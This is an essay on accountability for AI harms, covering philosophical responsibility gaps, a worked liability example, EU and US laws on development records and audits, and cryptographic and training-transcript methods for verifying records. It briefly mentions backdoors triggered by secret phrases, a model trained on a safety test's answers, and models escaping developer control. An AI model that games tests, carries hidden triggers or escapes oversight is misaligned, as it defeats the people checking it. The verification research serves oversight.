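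Nissenbaum and three colleagues restated the barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022). Machine learning makes the problem of many hands worse, because a bias can enter at any stage of development and grow at the next. Lechterman doubts that anyone could always separate the contributions, but Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". Development records help most with this barrier, but only if every organisation in the chain keeps them.

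Programmers have long excused bugs as an inevitable part of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a good model has an error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate in tests and equally accurate in hospitals. Its engineers could excuse every missed tumour by saying that the model performs as promised. This comes close to blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues answer that the margin of error results from human decisions. A record of who accepted a 6 per cent error rate, and why, makes it harder for the company to present that rate as unavoidable.

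What counts as an acceptable excuse can also change. Many researchers came to expect developers to find and correct discrimination by models, though they could have dismissed it as another unavoidable error. Cooper and colleagues hope that other harms, such as violations of privacy, will come to be treated the same way.

Better records would do little to stop companies from owning software while avoiding liability for it. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while using their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm, and some cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Even complete records are no use to an injured person if the company can lawfully withhold them and has excluded compensation by contract.

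### Four gaps and what records can do about each

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, the culpability gap, in which harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps before AI did. The gaps matter, they argue, because people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and because victims are less likely to receive compensation.

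Development records can narrow the culpability gap by exposing false excuses. A manager who claims that nobody could have foreseen an accident will struggle to defend that claim if a test report on file predicted it. But when everyone was careful, good records make the gap more obvious, because they prove that nobody was at fault.

The moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and can't tell the patient how the system reached it. If the developer had published its test results, the doctor could explain why she trusted the system in general, but not why it reached this diagnosis, which is probably what the patient wants to know.

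Records could do more to narrow the public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from officials who dealt with citizens directly to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. An agency's contract could require the contractor to keep records and give the agency access to them. The agency would then have no excuse for failing to tell a claimant which rule the contractor had programmed, or who had approved it.

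The active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. A mandatory impact assessment would require her to address those effects, but she could fill in the form without changing her mind.

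Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think that explainable models would close all these gaps, or that they are always needed to close them. They argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knew that nobody could adequately predict or explain its behaviour. They want at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand the system's limits and to accept that others may justly hold that person responsible. A developer could easily show that it had met this requirement by naming the person in the release record.

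### Releasing an unpredictable system as a choice

The example of the car company's manager suggests a direct reply to Matthias, which *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) develops in detail. In the paper's example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Under the paper's strict definition of control, the commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation where she gave the order and in none where she did not. By this test she did not control the bombing of these soldiers, since in a similar situation the drone might have chosen another target or none, but she did control whether the drone might bomb anyone at all.

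Himmelreich believes that control over a risk is enough for responsibility. He compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. The commander's intentions were much better than the killer's, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission in which a ranger and the injured climber both die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy but must still answer for the decision to take the risk.

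Matthias anticipated part of this reply and rejected it. He wrote that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that work almost perfectly, does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid errors, so it cannot help decide who is responsible. He and Himmelreich disagree about whether a responsible person must control the particular harm or only the chance of harm. Himmelreich's answer, that controlling the chance is enough, fits ordinary judgements about risk better. Drunk drivers do not control whether they meet a pedestrian, but people still blame them for driving.

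However, the argument covers only control. Himmelreich sets aside what the commander knew and assumes that she had a real option not to deploy the drone. A commercial developer can nearly always delay a release, and its test reports and approval files can help establish what it knew about the risk. In a related argument about self-learning weapons, HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, holds that control is a matter of degree and that designers and manufacturers who had the relevant information share responsibility for bad outcomes.

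In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further and claims that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Most people would be appalled if the driver said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up a self-driving car when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone, and Carol and Dan each owe the victims an explanation.

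On Kiener's account, people who must answer for a harm can still avoid blame by showing that they exercised due diligence. Development records are useful for this, since Carol's answer will be more convincing if dated test results support it. But Kiener allows that it may be enough to say that one did one's best and failed for reasons beyond one's control. Bovens's definition of accountability requires more, because the forum must also be able to impose consequences. Kiener also admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, and that having so many responsible people creates practical difficulties.

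Others reject the problem as Matthias posed it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a gap, and so disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* considers whether someone could volunteer in advance to be responsible for a system. It accepts that volunteering might create a duty to answer for the system, but not that it could make the volunteer liable to blame or punishment. A developer that appoints a "responsible executive" may therefore have someone to answer questions without that person being culpable. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* takes the unusual view that society should sometimes welcome these gaps.

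### Whether a company can answer when its staff cannot

Suppose an engineer knows that a warehouse robot's sensors fail in the cold, a salesperson knows that a customer's warehouse is unheated, and the manager who approves the sale has heard from neither. After an accident, each of the three might have a reasonable excuse. The company has a much weaker one, because it had both facts and had organised its work so that nobody put them together. Himmelreich cites the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List among those who argue that some groups can be responsible in their own right. On that view, the company could answer for the accident even if no employee could.

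The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that rejects group responsibility for AI. According to that paper, the people who develop a system are connected only by their involvement with a machine, which is not enough to make them a single moral or legal agent. They also come and go, so it can be unclear what each of them contributed.

This is a good objection to treating everyone who worked on a system as one group. The people who compiled a public dataset and the staff of a hospital that uses the final product may never have heard of each other. The objection is much weaker against a single company, which has managers, property and a legal identity that outlasts its employees, like the banks in Bryson's comparison. Staff turnover is also a reason to keep records, since the engineer's note about the sensors remains on file after the engineer has left.

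A company cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and Himmelreich notes that philosophers have found responsibility gaps in groups as well as in machines. A forum can still question a company, penalise it and make it change its procedures, though a fine paid by shareholders may not satisfy someone who wants a culprit to suffer.

### A careful developer and a £48,000 loss

Suppose a company builds an AI agent that pays bills for small businesses. Before release, its staff test the agent on thousands of simulated accounts, hire outside testers and correct the faults they find. They require human approval for payments above £5,000, try the agent with volunteers, and warn customers plainly that it can make mistakes. Competitors take the same precautions, and dated records prove that the company took each of them. The chief executive signs a release memo estimating that about one of the company's 20,000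 customers will suffer a serious payment error each year.

A bakery uses the agent as instructed. One weekend the agent treats two flour suppliers with similar names as the same firm and makes twelve payments of £4,000 to the wrong one. That supplier goes bankrupt before the bakery can recover the £48,000. No test had produced this error, and nobody can explain why the agent made it after months of telling the suppliers apart.

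The records settle whether the company was at fault by the standards of its industry. They show that it skipped no customary check and ignored no warning. They also show who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, so the chief executive has something to answer for on both Himmelreich's view and Kiener's. But they do not determine who should bear the loss, which depends on the legal rule:

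| Rule | Effect of the development records | Who bears the £48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, where the bakery must prove carelessness | They give the bakery nothing to use against the company | The bakery |
| Negligence with the burden reversed, as Bryson proposes | The company uses them to prove that it took due care | The bakery |
| Strict liability, where the company pays without proof of fault | Proof of care does not excuse the company | The company, which may pass the cost to its customers |
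| A compensation fund | They may help the fund to set contributions | Everyone who pays into the fund |

Before accepting that the company was careful, a court might ask whether the company should have limited the agent's total spending as well as each payment, even if no competitor did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a similar question in response to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI accidents to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is culpable, provided that the builders made failures as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not decide it alone. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely on professional opinion alone, because a whole profession can be too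 conservative or favour its own members.

Under strict liability, compensation does not depend on fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for a range of harms with many contributors, because it moves the bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. In this example, the company could cover one such loss a year by charging each customer an extra £2.40. It would also have a financial reason to limit the agent's total spending if the limit cost less than the losses it prevented. Under a negligence rule that followed industry custom, the company would have much less reason to do more than its competitors.

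Matthias would object that it is unjust to make the company pay for something it could not control. This objection is persuasive against punishment but much less so against compensation. The bakery could not control the agent either, and somebody who did nothing wrong will bear the loss under any rule. The company at least chose the risk, estimated it and earned money from it. Lechterman attributes a similar view to Nissenbaum, who thought that people could be accountable for harm caused by a pet or a technological artefact without being responsible for it.

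Strict liability has drawbacks too. If customers know that the company will always pay, they may watch the agent less closely. The bakery must still prove that the agent caused the loss, which may require operating logs that only the company holds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that some companies can easily afford to pay, and that liability does nothing about risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm. A developer that must pay regardless of fault has less reason to document its care, unless a regulator or an insurer demands the records.

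Compensation also does not answer the bakery's questions. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being liable, which means compensating the victim, from being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for the harm. An insurer could pay the bakery £48,000 within a week, but the bakery might still never learn who approved the agent's release or whether the company fixed the fault.

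## Laws that attach consequences to development records

The company could refuse to tell the bakery who had approved the payment agent unless a law required it to. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have recently written several such laws. They differ in which records they require, who may see them, and what happens to a developer that has none. The EU specifies what a developer's files must contain and lets some injured people obtain them through a court. American states have focused on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

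### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its most detailed record-keeping duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, a developer must write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and must keep it up to date. An annex requires the developer to describe its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and how the team tested the system. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Kroll, as well as Selbst and Barocas, wanted much of this in 2018.

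Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that investigators can identify the situations in which it became dangerous. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for each. A process auditor could use these procedures as a checklist. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but logs need to be kept for only six months, so they could be deleted before an injured person finds a lawyer.

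Developers answer mainly to a national regulator, which can demand these records, whereas a rejected job applicant cannot. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the developer certifies its own compliance, so outsiders might not read the file until something goes wrong. If the file is missing, the regulator can order the developer to correct this, even if the system has harmed nobody, and can take the system off the market if the developer does not comply. Fines for breaching the developer's duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving a regulator false or incomplete information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

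None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their developers later change the design significantly. A company that releases a CV filter in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to write the file.

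The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect earlier. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new models to document how they trained and tested each model and what the evaluations found. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, up to the same 3 per cent or €15 million. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

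Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents too. OpenAI told the AI Office about a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limitations, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

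### The Product Liability Directive and withheld evidence

An injured person in Europe can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive replaces a 1985 law, expressly treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

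The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU confirmed in a correction published in May. A chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 would still fall under the 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws, and no court can have applied the new rules yet.

If the chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose had come out a month later, the patient's claim would go roughly as follows:

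1. The patient sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and the hospital's notes.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, which might include its test results on questions about medicines.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
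4. If an overdose is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The developer may try to rebut either presumption, but its best evidence is probably in the files it withheld.

This comes close to Bryson's reversed burden of proof, though it applies only when the developer withholds evidence. Otherwise, the patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can take steps to protect trade secrets, which weakens one of the standard excuses for refusing access. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so it would not have to accept hundreds of reams of printed records like those in Ananny and Crawford's example.

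The presumption clearly applies to a developer that hides a record, but less clearly to one that never made the record. The directive requires a defendant to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never tested its chatbot on medical questions, or never wrote down the results, has nothing to disclose and could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything.

Other rules partly fill this gap. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient can show that they are likely. An opaque model could therefore weaken the developer's position. The AI Act can also require the developer to create the missing record. A claimant who proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of harm gains another presumption of defect, though lawyers will probably argue about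 whether a duty to keep documents counts as such a requirement. For nearly a year after the directive takes effect, a court could ask the developer of a high-risk system for documents that the AI Act does not yet require.

Records also help developers defend themselves. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective and stricter than industry custom, so showing that its own staff were unaware of the problem or that its competitors ran the same tests does not help the developer. A developer might still argue that nobody knew how to find a particular fault in a large neural network, and for some faults this would be true. Member states may remove the defence for certain categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

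The directive answers some objections from the debate about responsibility gaps. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the ground that a defect arose later if the cause was software still under its control. The manufacturer also cannot exclude liability by contract, so terms of service would not protect it as they do in Cooper and colleagues' account of ownership without liability. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. The bakery would get no compensation for its misdirected payments, and neither would a job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV filter.

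### Illustration: how missing records change the incentive to take care

A simple calculation shows why it matters who suffers when evidence is missing. Suppose that a developer can test its chatbot thoroughly on medical questions at a cost of *c*. If it skips the tests, the chatbot will injure a patient, who will sue. Let *p* be the chance that the patient proves the developer was at fault, and *D* the damages that the developer then has to pay. A developer that cares only about money will run the tests if

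*c* < *p* × *D*

Suppose the tests cost €500,000 and the damages would be €1 million. The values of *p* below are hypothetical too.

| What the court has | *p* | Expected damages, *p* × *D* | Does a €500,000 test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full development records | 0.8 | €800,000 | Yes |
| No records, and the patient must prove fault | 0.3 | €300,000 | No |
| No records, and the court presumes fault | 0.9 | €900,000 | Yes |

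If the developer kept full records, the patient can use them to show that it didn't run the medical tests it should have. Without them, the patient has only the conversation and perhaps an expert's opinion as evidence, and the developer saves money by being careless. Keeping no records cuts a careless developer's expected damages by €500,000. A law that requires developers to take care but leaves the victim to prove carelessness can therefore discourage record-keeping.

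Under the presumption, a careless developer instead does slightly worse by withholding the file than by handing it over. A careful developer also gains a reason to keep records, since tests do not prevent every accident and it may need to show that it ran them. If the records cost €50,000, testing and documentation together still cost far less than the €900,000 in expected damages. The rule's drawback is that a careful developer that loses its files could have to pay as if it had been careless.

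The same arithmetic works for the Product Liability Directive if *p* is the chance that the patient proves a defect rather than fault. But a presumption helps only people who go to court. If one injured patient in ten realises that the chatbot was to blame and sues, the developer's chance of paying falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the expected damages fall to €90,000, so the developer would skip the tests again. This is a good reason to let regulators ask for the records before anyone complains.

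### California's "trust but verify" law

The American laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier developers that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, several state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

The best known of these laws is California's SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far it involved outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not punish employees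 who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The most important violation under SB 53 is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Before the law, a developer could announce that it would test every model for a dangerous ability and then quietly skip the test. Now the state can hold the developer to that announcement, and internal test records become evidence of whether it ran the tests.

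The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this approach as a response to an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

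This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows which practices work, a problem that Kroll and Lechterman also describe. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 as enacted does much more for trust than for verification. It does not require an independent audit, so the state depends on what companies publish, on incident reports and on employees who come forward. Employees are particularly useful because they may know what a company left out of its records. Ziosi acknowledges that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

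The law also covers only a narrow class of harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from particular causes, such as a model helping someone make weapons or escaping its developer's control. The law would probably not cover a chatbot that gave a thousand patients bad advice about medicines, one at a time.

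### What New York and Illinois add

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it to resemble California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies an oversight office as the other main addition to California's approach. The office gives developers a forum in Bovens's sense, because its staff are responsible for reading what developers submit and asking them about it.

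New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the state's House passed it unanimously. The technology lobby fought the bill, though according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

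Illinois requires large developers to publish a framework much like California's. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework includes the thresholds for deciding that a model has become dangerous, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the measures that ensure staff follow the framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A forum can then see when a company relaxed a safety rule and what reason it gave at the time.

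Each year, the developer must also hire an auditor with expertise in frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a software vendor's page, gives the maximum penalty as $3 million per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

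An Illinois audit is a real process audit, and it should make false claims about safety practices riskier. Its weakness is that the company writes most of the standard it is audited against. Suppose one developer promises to test each model for a month with outside experts but tests for only three weeks, while another promises two days of testing by its own staff and does exactly that. The auditor would have to report a deviation by the first developer and could give the second a clean report. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because journalists and rival companies can see when one promises little.

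The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to the securities laws, which require companies to publish information and leave the public to judge it. The comparison is useful but too favorable to the Illinois law. Investors who lose money because a company lied in its accounts can often sue, and they can sell their shares, but people who live near the victims of an AI-assisted attack don't have those options.

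Other states are trying to build the auditing profession that Illinois will need. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws, one starting work on standards for independent verification organisations and the other barring unregistered auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. The coalition is an advocacy group that supported these measures. Its comparison with financial auditing includes a warning, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before both companies collapsed. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, even if the statute requires independence.

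### The federal FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a national system that would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would set duties for companies of three sizes, and larger companies would also have to meet the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
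| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

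The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The developer would have to keep the full report while it had a frontier model in use and for five years afterward. If it redacted anything in what it published, it would have to explain why, keep the redacted information for five years and send the government an unredacted copy.

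According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the licensed verifier would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate, while the yearly auditor checks only whether the company followed its chosen framework. The developer that promised two days of testing could pass the audit and still fail the verifier's assessment.

Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death. The bill leaves each verifier to propose its own methods, which a Commerce Department official must approve before granting a licence. This leaves open what counts as sufficient care, but it takes the decision away from the developer, which is better than letting a company judge itself against its own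 promises.

The verifier would also be in a much stronger position than METR was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. It would have to describe any material limits on its access. The developer would have 14 days to send the verifier a plan for correcting the problems, and the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough. These rules would apply to models the developer used only internally as well as those it released.

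However, the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. In the earlier calculation, *p* would be close to zero for a verifier that was merely careless. The main deterrent to carelessness would have to be the threat of losing its licence, which depends on an attentive regulator.

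Under the federal bill, a developer that broke the reporting or audit rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately. A violation that continued for a year could therefore cost up to $365 million. For a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, the 3 per cent maximum in the EU's AI Act would be $150 million. The same company takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so a single fine of that size, like the maximum in California, is unlikely to change its behaviour unless the publicity does.

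The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

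In exchange, Congress would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That would displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though states could still enforce general laws, such as negligence, and rules about children or deployers. The bill does not make this ban depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the duty to publish safety information, for instance as a violation of free speech, the ban on state laws might survive with nothing to replace them.

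Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees when they introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

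### Written duties and actual conduct

A statute sets the maximum penalty for a missing or false record, but the chance that anyone will impose it depends on whether regulators ask for the files and have staff who understand them, and whether courts order companies to hand them over. Even a severe penalty has little effect on developers who expect nobody to check their records.

As of December 2026, there has been little time to see how these laws work in practice. Of the laws described here, only SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already bind developers. The others start between next week and August 2028, and legislators may change them again, as the EU did less than a week before some of its rules were due to start. The wording of a law also cannot show whether a developer's technical documentation records the real reasons for its choices or reasons that its lawyers wrote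 afterwards.

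## Technical tests of whether records are true and what audits reveal

A law can require a developer to keep records, but readers still have to decide whether to believe them. Computer scientists have developed ways to check some of these records without relying on the developer's word. Others have tested how much even truthful records reveal about what a model will do. In most of these experiments the researchers planted the faults themselves, so the results do not show how often real developers falsify records.

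### Sealing a record without publishing it

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose has a test report showing that 4 per cent of the chatbot's answers about medicines were wrong. After the patient sues, a manager changes the figure to 0.4 per cent. A court that sees only the altered report has no reason to doubt it.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed preventing this with a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. Software produces an opening key and a short code from the report, typically 128 or 256 bytes however long the report is. The developer publishes the code on the day of release, perhaps in a newspaper, and keeps the report and the key private. Nobody can work out the report from the code. If a court later orders disclosure, the developer hands over the report and the key,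 and anyone can check them against the published code. The check fails if even a single digit has been changed.

A commitment proves that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true, because a developer can commit to an invented test result as easily as a real one. A developer could also commit to both an honest report and a flattering one, then reveal whichever it preferred, unless a rule allowed only one commitment per release.

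The developer might also claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the developer and assume that the missing file would have counted against it. American courts may already do this when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, and the EU's new presumption of defect works in a similar way.

Some developers have good reasons never to disclose certain files, which may contain trade secrets or customers' private data. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove a statement about such a file without revealing it. For example, a lender could publish cryptographic commitments to its lending rule, an applicant's data and its decision, which fix the contents of each without revealing them. It could then prove that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision. If the lender uses the same commitment to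 the rule for every applicant, outsiders can tell that it applied the same rule to all of them. It could also prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

Kroll and colleagues say these tools mainly establish "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. They acknowledge that the rules may still be bad. The tools work best when designers include them from the start, because a record sealed after a dispute has begun is unlikely to persuade a court.

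### Checking a training transcript

Claims about training are harder to check than test reports. An auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a cheaper method.

Their method relies on the way training works. The software takes a batch of data, calculates how to adjust the model's numbers so that it does slightly better on that batch, makes the adjustment and moves on to the next batch. Developers routinely save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Choi and colleagues would have the developer give the auditor a training transcript, made up of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The check then runs roughly as follows:

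1. Before training, the developer calculates a random seed from the dataset itself. The seed determines the model's starting numbers and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the dataset changes the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset later that would have led to the same model.
2. The developer trains the model, saves the checkpoints and hands over the transcript.
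3. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting numbers and the data order match it.
4. The auditor tests the checkpoints on a small sample of the data. Models temporarily memorise what they have just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the transcript places immediately before it. A checkpoint that the developer made up will not show this pattern.
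5. The auditor measures how far the model's numbers moved between checkpoints. A sudden jump suggests that the developer joined two different training runs together.
6. The auditor repeats the training for any suspicious segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Sampling 1 per cent of the data was enough for the memorisation test, and their new tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training, not counting any repeated segments. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two runs or contained invented checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had left out as little as 5 per cent of the data in a segment.

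The method is much worse at detecting data that a developer secretly added. An auditor can't check whether a model has memorised a text without knowing that the text exists. Repeating the right segment would reveal the addition, but the auditor has to choose that segment. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase.

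This is a serious weakness for accountability, because a developer usually has more to hide about data it used than about data it left out. For example, it might have trained on pirated books, or on the answers to a safety test its model later passed. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily and in which the model produces the data during training.

### Repeating a random sample of the training

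Later work has mostly tried to make repeated training more exact and harder to anticipate. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints before the random numbers that select segments for checking are generated, so it doesn't know which parts of the run it could safely falsify.

The chance of catching a false record depends on how many steps are false. If a run has *N* steps, *k* of them are false and the auditor checks *s* at random, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

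1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

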